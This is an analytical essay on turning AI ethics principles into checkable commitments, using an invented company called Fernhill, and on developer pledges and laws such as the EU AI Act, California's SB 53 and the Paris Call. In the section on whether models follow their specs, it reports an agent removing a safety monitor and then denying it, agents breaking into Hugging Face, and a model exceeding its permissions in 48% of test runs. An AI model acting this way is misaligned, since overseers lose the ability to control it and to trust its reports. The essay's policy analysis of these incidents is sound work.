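Suppose a hiring system selects 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones in both groups, which satisfies equality of odds. If half of group A are suitable, the system selects 50% of the group. If a fifth of group B are suitable, it selects 32%, which violates demographic parity. The shares selected could match only if the groups were equally suitable, or if the system picked suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which would make it useless. In many real cases, no useful system could qualify for the top answer. The Group presents its tables as work in progress, so this mistake is forgivable, but a company filling in the form might never notice that it had to choose between two ideas of fairness.

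| Step | What somebody decides | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Which concerns count, and how to define them | Other reasonable definitions |
| Norm or criterion | What respecting the value means in this setting | People and uses outside the setting |
| Requirement | What somebody must do, how well and by when | Any reason to do better than the minimum |
| Indicator | Which question will show whether they did it | Whatever nobody asks about |
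| Evidence | Which records or tests answer the question, and who collects them | Failures that the records miss |

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), think the VCIO model moves too quickly from values to criteria. They add a level between them for principles, which they treat as guides to action, while values are desirable states. Their three values are understanding, justice and well-being. Transparency would probably count as a principle that serves understanding, so a disclosure nobody can understand would fail its purpose. They tried the model on a robot that searches for radiological hazards and on face-swapping software, and argue that any such list has to be adapted to the system in question.

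In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers start a project by listing the nuance they may lose when they translate their goals into a concrete task. The list takes little effort to write, and an outsider could use it to see what the developer knew it was leaving out.

### Four worked examples

Fernhill is an invented company with an invented chat assistant. Its commitments are illustrations, and no real developer has made them.

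The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index found that none of the companies it assessed adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported. Fernhill could start its work on transparency with this gap. The norm would be that outsiders can judge how much memorisation raised a score. Fernhill would therefore have to publish an overlap figure with each score, and someone else with access to the training data would have to check it. A novelist still couldn't learn from these figures whether Fernhill used her book. A search for identical wording would also miss test questions that are paraphrased in the training data.

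One question in the VCIO table for accountability is whether the company has an ombudsperson, and the best answer is that it has established and openly announced one. A company could truthfully give that answer even if its ombudsperson had no power to decide anything. Fernhill's stronger norm is that people with a complaint should be able to get a binding decision from someone outside the company. The norm also sets a deadline for replies, which measures only their speed.

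Of the four principles, justice loses the most meaning when it is turned into a commitment that can be checked. Fernhill chooses to work on the quality of answers in different languages, which leaves out fair procedures and respect for dialects. It might first require every language to score within five points of the best. But if English scored 90% and Telugu 70%, Fernhill could comply by making its English answers worse until they scored 75%, without helping anyone. Rawls's difference principle is about how well the worst-off do, so Fernhill also needs a minimum score for every language.

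User education has no VCIO table to start from. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, from a European project on farming technology, breaks the related value of user autonomy into norms and requirements. One norm is to avoid steering users' decisions, and the requirements include showing people their options with the pros and cons of each. A course also needs a statement of what people should be able to do after taking it. Fernhill's statement is that they should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

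| Principle | Vague version | Version that somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "We are open about how well our models perform." | From 1 March 2027, Fernhill's head of testing will publish with every test score the share of the questions that also appear in the training data, and how the team looked for them. An outside auditor will check a sample every quarter and publish the results. If a figure is missing or wrong, Fernhill will withdraw the score from its website and advertising within seven days. |
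| Accountability | "We take complaints seriously." | From 1 March 2027, Fernhill's complaints team will answer every written complaint of harm within 30 days. An independent ombudsman will decide disputed cases and can order Fernhill to pay up to €20,000. Every six months, the ombudsman will publish response times, decisions and any unpaid awards. If Fernhill misses the deadline, it will pay the complainant €200 and the case will go straight to the ombudsman. |
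| Justice | "Our assistant works for everyone." | By 30 June 2027, Fernhill's language team will ensure that the assistant correctly answers at least 85% of 1,000 questions about public services in each of 20 named languages, with none more than five points behind the best. A university will write and mark the test, and publish every score by 31 July. Until a language passes, Fernhill will refund half the fees of subscribers who use it. |
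| User education | "We help people to use AI wisely." | By 30 June 2027, Fernhill's education team will offer a free course, and a university will randomly assign 2,000 volunteers to take it or wait. A month later, those who took it should accept at least ten percentage points fewer wrong answers than the others, and reject at most three points more right ones. The university will publish the results by 31 December, whatever they are. If the course fails, Fernhill will replace it and will not cite it in disputes over users' mistakes. |

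The figures are judgements, and a critic could reasonably ask why 85% is good enough for a question about disability benefits. Van de Poel calls setting a minimum for each value "satisficing". With this method, Fernhill doesn't have to work out how many points of Telugu accuracy are worth one prompt reply to a complaint. The AI Ethics Impact Group similarly treats indicators as necessary conditions that cannot replace one another, so an excellent course would not make up for a failed language test. In the Transparency Index, by contrast, a company can make up for a missing point on data with a point for its terms of use.

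Fernhill would also impose most of these penalties on itself. They would be more credible if it wrote them into its contracts, because customers could then ask a court to enforce them.

### Company promises and instructions to a model

A developer can also publish instructions for its model, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, a November 2026 paper by Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, reports that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents but have little independent guidance on how to write them.

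Documents that instruct a model sometimes also contain promises about the company's own conduct. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opened with red-line principles that the company committed itself to upholding, and then gave direct instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes another promise, that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, the company will never use system prompts to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. The corresponding instruction to the model is to be objective unless somebody explicitly asks for something else.

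The promise and the instruction need different evidence. An investigator would check the promise by reading the system prompts and questioning the people who wrote them. A researcher would check the instruction by putting hundreds of questions to the model and grading the answers. OpenAI could keep its promise while ChatGPT still gave slanted answers because of its training. A company could also break a promise about its system prompts in a way that the researcher's questions didn't reveal.

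### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The constitution includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic relies mostly on explaining to the model what it hopes the model will value and why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's text as principles and rules of action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October changes widened the difference, partly because OpenAI removed sections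 on loving humanity and being curious.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | One of the five values. It covers what the model knows, what it has done and how sure it is. | Almost an absolute rule, which excludes even white lies. |
| Fairness | Not one of the five. The nearest parts are objectivity by default and care for the circumstances of people affected. | One of many values for Claude to weigh. Claude should also treat political questions even-handedly and refuse to help businesses discriminate illegally against users. |
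| Helping people to think for themselves | Comes under human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. | Claude should encourage independent thinking and avoid fostering a dependence that people would not endorse on reflection. |

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI defines its five core values. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) adds that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear and can take a side when asked.

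The documents probably differ less on honesty in practice than in principle. In March 2026, OpenAI described truthfulness as a default that a user could override with an explicit instruction, whereas Anthropic allows Claude almost no exceptions. But Anthropic does not count a requested short story or persuasive essay as a lie, and fiction and persuasion are the most common reasons to want something other than the plain truth.

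Both companies also want their models to help people think without taking over. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI uses the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. This kind of user education is difficult to grade because the same reminder can seem helpful to one person and nagging to another. Examples could settle some of these cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

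Neither text can supply accountability. A job applicant who thinks a model treated her unfairly needs somebody outside the conversation who can examine what happened, and no instruction to the model creates such a person. OpenAI calls the Spec "a transparency and accountability tool" because it helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. That is useful, but in Bovens's terms it gives a forum a standard to judge by and no power to act on a breach. Anthropic makes promises of its own in the constitution, but several are to Claude, such as preserving the weights of models it has released, and these do little for the applicant.

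### Does the model follow the text?

OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow the Spec, and gives several reasons in its March account. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months, so training can lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can never cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

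Constantin reports a practical example of this risk. A week before OpenAI published the new Spec, which lists honesty among its five values, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

In March OpenAI also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. The company reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but says a small part of this comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

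OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a more specific result. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the new model could still fail in use. As a rule of thumb, if a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, that is 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. Real tasks may also differ from the test in ways that affect the failure rate.

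The closest measurement to hand for Claude is Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. The test covers one instruction in Claude's long constitution, which Anthropic published after running the test.

Most of these figures come from the companies that wrote the instructions. Zhou, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical ChatGPT*, surveyed 36 people with an interest in ChatGPT, including developers, users and regulators. One concern was that accountability weakens when AI systems evaluate themselves without independent oversight. Outsiders can at least test a published text by writing their own scenarios for each instruction and comparing the results with the developer's.

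### When the indicator replaces the value

Critics of this approach object that people start to pursue the indicator and forget the value. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tended to break down once governments used them for control. Fernhill's complaints team could meet its deadline by sending everyone a refusal on day 29. Its language team could train the assistant on questions like those in the test, so that Telugu speakers got good answers about pensions but poor ones about everything else.

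The objection is more serious for things that nobody measures. Fernhill has language scores but no measure of respect, so "justice" inside the company could gradually come to mean the language scores. Staff who wanted to stop the assistant from rewriting people's dialects would struggle to get a budget for it. Measuring procedures does not solve this. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns that a framework that looks only at process may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

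Better measures answer part of the objection, though they don't help with a value that nobody has thought to measure. Fernhill's course has to reduce the number of wrong answers people accept without making them reject many more right ones, so teaching people to distrust every answer would fail. The university can write new language questions each year and keep them secret until after the test. The Group combines tests of the system with checks on how people developed and used it, because each can catch what the other misses.

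Van de Poel suggests also reading the hierarchy from the bottom up, asking what each requirement is for. If Fernhill's staff can justify a requirement only by saying that the annual report needs a number, they should probably replace it. The right requirement can also change. Safety rules for steel boats, for example, do not suit plastic ones. Products can also have unexpected effects, as when an energy-saving appliance is so cheap to run that people use it more. Fernhill's course might make people confident enough to ask the assistant much riskier questions, and its trial would not detect that. A commitment therefore needs a date for somebody to review whether it still serves its purpose.

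Fernhill could also let the ombudsman find that it had treated someone unfairly even when it had met the indicators, for example by replying on time. This would restore some of the judgement that the indicators removed, but it would also make the commitment less predictable. Fernhill could not know in advance exactly what would count as a breach, and two ombudsmen might disagree. That seems acceptable when somebody has suffered serious harm, but a fixed rule is better for a routine duty such as publishing an overlap figure.

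Critics of indicators also have to consider what would replace them. Nobody can game a vague promise like "We take complaints seriously", but only because nothing would count as breaking it. A required minimum of 750 square centimetres per hen may still leave hens miserable, but it lets an inspector act against a farmer who gives them only 400 each.

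## What have developers promised, and what does the law require of them?

The largest developers have made voluntary promises since 2023, and the European Union and California now have laws that bind these developers. Most of these promises and laws are specific about what a developer must disclose, but only the laws let officials punish a developer that fails to comply. Duties to treat people fairly are much vaguer, and none of the promises or laws gives developers a specific duty to educate the public.

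### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Each promised to have people inside and outside the company search its models for weaknesses before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers learned in training) from theft, and to encourage people to report flaws. The companies also agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", covering safety tests, serious limitations and effects on fairness and bias. They promised to give people a way to recognise AI-made audio and images, but not text.

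The commitments to test and report applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which left out GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies meant their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Nobody was assigned to check whether they complied, and the document set no penalty. A company that broke a promise could still have faced a claim from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers. But the Commission would have had to show that the promise was clear enough to mislead somebody, so vaguer promises carried less legal risk.

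The companies made loose promises about both justice and user education. They said they would prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias and help citizens understand what the technology can and cannot do. They did not specify who would provide this education, who would receive it, or by when.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Many of its eleven actions resemble the White House commitments. For example, organisations should "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Under the code, they should also publish their risk governance policies, manage their training data to reduce harmful bias, and support digital literacy among the public.

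A code that says only what companies should do is hard to enforce, so the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor what companies did. The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations that choose to take part answer a common seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident management and labels for AI content. The OECD publishes their answers, so readers can compare how companies responded to the same question. However, the companies report on themselves, and the OECD does not audit them. A company that answers poorly or not at all faces criticism at most.

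### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, among them Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. A few others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model approached those thresholds. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

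This promise was more exact than any in the earlier documents because it specified a document and a deadline. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody outside the company had the power to reject them. On accountability, the signatories promised to assign responsibility for the framework inside the company and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in the process. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The promises include nothing about fairness between groups or user education.

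### What Europe requires of a model's developer

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A few weeks earlier, the European Commission had published a code of practice that spells out those duties. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. According to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a developer can rely on the code to show that it complies, while one that does not follow the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means". Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

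The code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, in which developers record a model's size, design and release date, how they trained it, and why they made the main design choices. They also describe where the data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how much computing power and energy they used. They have to keep the form up to date and save old versions for ten years after the model's release.

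Different readers get different information from the form. A firm that wants to build a product on the model can learn the model's acceptable uses, the inputs it takes and the kind of data it was trained on. The developer must normally answer the firm's further questions within 14 days. Only the authorities can get the figures for computing power and energy, and they have to ask for them. The public has no right to any of this information, although signatories to the code are "encouraged to consider" publishing some of it. Islam and Zaman would have found many of the facts they were looking for in these forms if they had been able to read them.

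Another line requires a developer to disclose how it dealt with bias in the training data, but sets no standard for the result.

The Act requires developers to publish only one document, a summary of their training data. It must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used. For pages they collected from the web themselves, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

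A large developer that collected pages from two million domains would name 200,000 of them. A national newspaper could probably confirm that the developer had used its site, but a novelist whose book was on a little-known site might not find that site on the list. Even if she did, she would not know whether the developer had taken her book, because the template does not require developers to list individual works. The developer also needs a policy for complying with copyright law, and under the code, copyright holders have a contact for complaints.

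Developers of free, open-source models do not have to supply the documentation, but they must still provide the public summary and the copyright policy. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines for these reports, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. It also requires every signatory to assess four risks, which do not include discrimination: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

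### Article 50: telling people that they face AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires transparency towards people who talk with an AI system or come across its output. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time the conversation begins. The notice must be clear and meet accessibility rules for disabled people. Unlike California's SB 243, Article 50 does not require the chatbot to repeat the notice.

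The provider can leave the notice out if the fact is obvious to somebody "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception is sensible for a programming tool with "AI" in its name, but it could fail the people most likely to be deceived, since a confused or very lonely user may not fit that description. The Act requires the provider to consider the context of use, so a regulator could reasonably expect more from an AI companion for elderly people than from a tool for engineers.

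Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The duty does not cover standard editing help, such as correcting spelling, or changes that do not substantially alter the user's input. To mark a picture, a provider can attach a signed record to the file or hide a pattern in the pixels. Plain text is harder to mark because a reader can copy the words without the file, and the words leave very little room for a hidden pattern.

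In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a method that marks text through its choice of words. At each step, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model favours one. Ordinary text uses the favoured half about 50% of the time, so a passage of *n* words contains about *n*/2 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If marked text uses that half 60% of the time, the same passage contains about 0.6*n*.

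| Length | Favoured words expected by chance | Favoured words in marked text | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 12.5 | 15 | 1 |
| 100 words | 50 | 60 | 2 |
| 400 words | 200 | 240 | 4 |

A result four standard deviations above average would happen by chance about three times in 100,000, so it is fairly strong evidence that the long passage carries the mark. The short passage's result is almost no evidence either way. Someone who rewrites the long passage in their own words will remove much of the mark.

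The Act allows for such difficulties by requiring marks to be effective and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". A voluntary code on marking, published in June 2026, and the Commission's July guidelines give providers more guidance. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that more than 180 organisations had signed the code by August. One of them, OpenAI, had extended its marks to audio and planned to extend them to text as standards matured. How much the law requires of a text chatbot will therefore depend on how strictly regulators interpret "technically feasible".

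Deployers have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and to label AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can print an AI-written report without telling readers, provided an editor has checked it. Many publishers will want to use this exemption, because people seem to be trusted much less when they disclose their use of AI. The exemption is defensible because readers have an editor to hold responsible for mistakes, but they can't decide for themselves how much the use of AI matters if they don't know about it.

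A man who lets a chatbot write his messages on a dating site does not have to disclose this under Article 50, because private users are not deployers.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed some duties and left others alone. The law firm Cobalt sets out the new timetable.

| Date | What begins | Effect of the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | None |
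| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, including marking by newly released systems | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems that were on the market before 2 August | Four extra months |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 |
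| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 |

The extra four months applied only to marking. From 2 August, chatbots already on the market had to disclose that they were AI, and deployers had to label deepfakes. Companies do not have to mark content that was in circulation before that date. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gives developers until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the model rules.

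### Who enforces the European rules

Developers had to follow the model rules for a year before the Commission gained the power to punish violations on 2 August 2026. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now demand documents, test a model and ask for access to its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

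It can also fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence, after giving it a chance to respond. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. A developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model can face a fine of the same size, which gives the AI Office much more power over developers than the OECD has with its questionnaire.

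The AI Office began to use these powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models. Its capacity is a worry, though, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

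Enforcement of Article 50 is more divided. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. If a clothing shop runs an assistant on another company's model, a national authority will normally supervise it. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, though small firms face whichever figure is lower. Only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact by March 2026, according to 高, although the deadline was August 2025.

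Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain. The authorities must take the complaint into account, but they do not have to rule on it or obtain compensation for the complainant. Someone harmed by a chatbot would still have to go to court for compensation, much as Jake Moffatt went to a tribunal.

A larger gap may be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If the models in such a case are unreleased, a developer could argue that the exemption applies. The AI Office could reply that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to deal with risks arising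 from "the development" as well as from use. The text gives some support to both readings.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and has stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law might not cover a developer that trains strong models with less computing power.

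A developer must publish a report with each new frontier model that states the model's languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

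Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement covers models before release, while it is less certain whether European law does. Employees who warn about catastrophic dangers are protected from retaliation and can sue if their employer breaks the rules.

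A large developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework. Breaking a promise like those made in Seoul, which once carried no penalty, can therefore now lead to a lawsuit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company with revenue in the billions, this is small compared with the European maximum.

This could reward companies for promising little, since a vague framework is harder to violate. The law limits the problem by listing subjects that the framework must cover, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, security and the use of outside assessors. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it sets no maximum level of risk for all companies, so a cautious developer may face stricter legal duties than a careless one.

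SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model that consistently ranked women below equally qualified men would be outside its scope. People with that complaint would have to rely on anti-discrimination laws.

### New Delhi and Paris

India hosted the next major summit in February 2026 and used it to raise different concerns. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that leading international developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam and Soket made two voluntary commitments. The first was to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that governments can make better policy on matters such as jobs. Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said this would involve "anonymised and aggregated insights", according to LatestLY. The second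 was to evaluate models in more languages and in the settings where people use them.

These promises address the problem of the Telugu speaker who gets worse answers than an English speaker. But they cover only evaluation, so a company could test its model in Telugu, publish a poor score and leave the model unchanged. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company can also ignore them without breaking the law.

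The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations as signatories, and notes that others could still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on both lists. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US treasury secretary joined the discussions.

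The developers that signed have promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They will also keep mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", a useful addition after the summer's incidents. Their promise about outside testing is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise without changing what it already does.

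Governments and developers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to share warnings about serious incidents. They recognise the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but do not commit to creating a joint body for handling incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise a need for clearer laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage.

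According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked any means of enforcement. It sets no deadlines, shared limits on risk or penalties. The signatories do promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise adds nothing in a country without such standards. Still, through the Call, rival companies and several governments accepted that developers should be able to shut down a model even before its release, and governments can build on that agreement when they write laws.

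### How well the instruments cover the four principles

In the table, "specific" means that the instrument states something a developer or deployer must do or publish, clearly enough for an outsider with the right access to check whether it was done. Voluntary promises can be specific. A "general aim" sets a direction but states nothing that can be checked in this way. A duty to report on bias counts under transparency, because a developer can fulfil it without treating anyone more fairly.

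| Instrument | Transparency | Accountability | Justice | User education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Specific: a report for each major release | General aim | General aim: research on bias | General aim: help citizens understand AI |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Specific: public reports on new systems | General aim | General aim: reduce harmful bias in data | General aim: support digital literacy |
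| Seoul, 2024 | Specific: a published safety framework | General aim: internal responsibility | Absent | Absent |
| EU model rules and code, 2025 | Specific: documentation and data summary | Specific: requests, inspections and fines | General aim: protect fundamental rights | Absent |
| SB 53, 2025 | Specific: framework and release reports | Specific: incident reports and penalties | Absent | Absent |
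| New Delhi, 2026 | General aim: insights into use | Absent | General aim: test more languages | Absent |
| EU Article 50, in force 2026 | Specific: notices, marks and labels | Specific: supervision and fines | Specific but narrow: accessible notices | Absent |
| Paris Call, 2026 | General aim: disclose abilities and risks | General aim | General aim: AI "widely available to all" | Absent |

All eight instruments address transparency, and six are specific about it. Three are specific about accountability, all of them laws. The only specific requirement on justice is that notices be accessible, and no instrument is specific about user education. Some of these grades are debatable. For example, the Paris Call's promise to disclose known risks could count as specific, though it does not specify when or in what form. Changing that grade would widen transparency's lead over the other principles.

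The education duty in Article 4 of the AI Act covers the staff of providers and deployers but not the public. The notices required by Article 50 might teach people a little by making them notice how often they encounter AI, but they don't help people decide whether to believe its output.

Transparency may fare best of the four principles because companies and governments can agree on it most easily. A company can often comply by publishing something it has already written, without changing its model. Governments that know less than the companies have good reason to ask for information before they set limits. It is also much easier to prove that a report is missing than that a model is unfair. But under the EU code and SB 53, much of the most useful information goes only to officials.

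Justice is harder to write into a rule for developers because what it requires depends on how a model is used. Anthis and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair for everything. European lawmakers instead put most of the AI Act's fairness duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and postponed those duties to December 2027. If a high-risk system is used to make a significant decision about someone, Article 86 will also let that person ask whoever used it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role. Existing law already forbids employers to reject applicants because of their race, whether or not a chatbot advised it. The table therefore understates the legal protection that people have or will soon have.

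That cannot explain everything, since a developer could promise a minimum standard in every language it advertises without knowing how each customer will use the model. The choice of subjects also reflects who wrote the documents. The Seoul commitments and SB 53 came from a debate about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which developers and safety researchers were far more prominent than job applicants. When India hosted the summit, languages and jobs became more prominent. One summit is weak evidence, but it suggests that the other documents leave out justice partly because nobody with the power to add it made it a priority.

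User education has faded from developers' promises even more than justice has. Both documents from 2023 mention it, but none of the later pledges does. As the promises became more specific, they focused on dangers that developers can test for in their own laboratories. The success of user education depends on millions of people outside the laboratory, and governments have no agreed test of what those people should know.

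## Have principles and promises changed what developers do?

Ethical principles have probably done little by themselves to change how developers behave. They have had more effect through lawmakers, who have turned some of them into legal duties, and through critics, who can quote them. Developers now publish more than they used to, but several have weakened or reinterpreted their promises when keeping them became expensive. Developers have also held back some models, though it is hard to tell how much this was due to their promises rather than to the law, bad publicity or commercial interest.

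### The comparison with medicine

Most AI principles come from medicine, where they have clearly influenced training and practice. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives four reasons not to expect them to have the same effect on developers.

Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and the law requires doctors to put their patients' interests first. But a developer's managers owe their main duty to shareholders, and a job applicant rejected by a recruiter's chatbot isn't even the developer's customer. Medicine also has centuries of professional history, including codes rewritten after its worst failures. AI developers come from many disciplines, share no such tradition, and may never find out who their decisions harmed.

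Hospitals have well-tested ways of applying principles to daily work, such as ethics committees that rule on difficult cases. Methods for building values into software also exist, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities, where they don't have to compete with sales targets. A doctor who behaves badly can lose her licence, but a software engineer usually doesn't need one and can keep working even if a professional body expels him.

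Mittelstadt cites a review of many earlier studies which found that simply having a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. He therefore wants binding accountability, independent audits and perhaps licences for people who develop high-risk systems. He also wants critics to examine whole businesses, because even a principled engineer can do little about her employer's business model.

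Some of this is now out of date. The EU and California can fine developers, and a few companies have unusual safeguards against their own shareholders, such as the trust outside Anthropic's board that receives the company's safety reports. But engineers still don't need a licence to build a language model, and most people harmed by one have no professional body to complain to.

The comparison may also overstate how well principles worked in medicine. The Tuskegee study went on for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code, until a newspaper story exposed it in 1972. Congress then passed a law creating the commission that wrote the Belmont Report. Even in medicine, the principles didn't have much force until publicity and a law backed them.

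### Are the principles useless?

Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that AI principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define a word like "justice" or "sustainability" to suit a product it has already designed. Even the oil industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because ethics gets so little attention in software companies and computing degrees that a code of ethics for one product cannot make up for it. They are toothless because nobody faces consequences for ignoring them. In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects but gave it no power to stop any of them.

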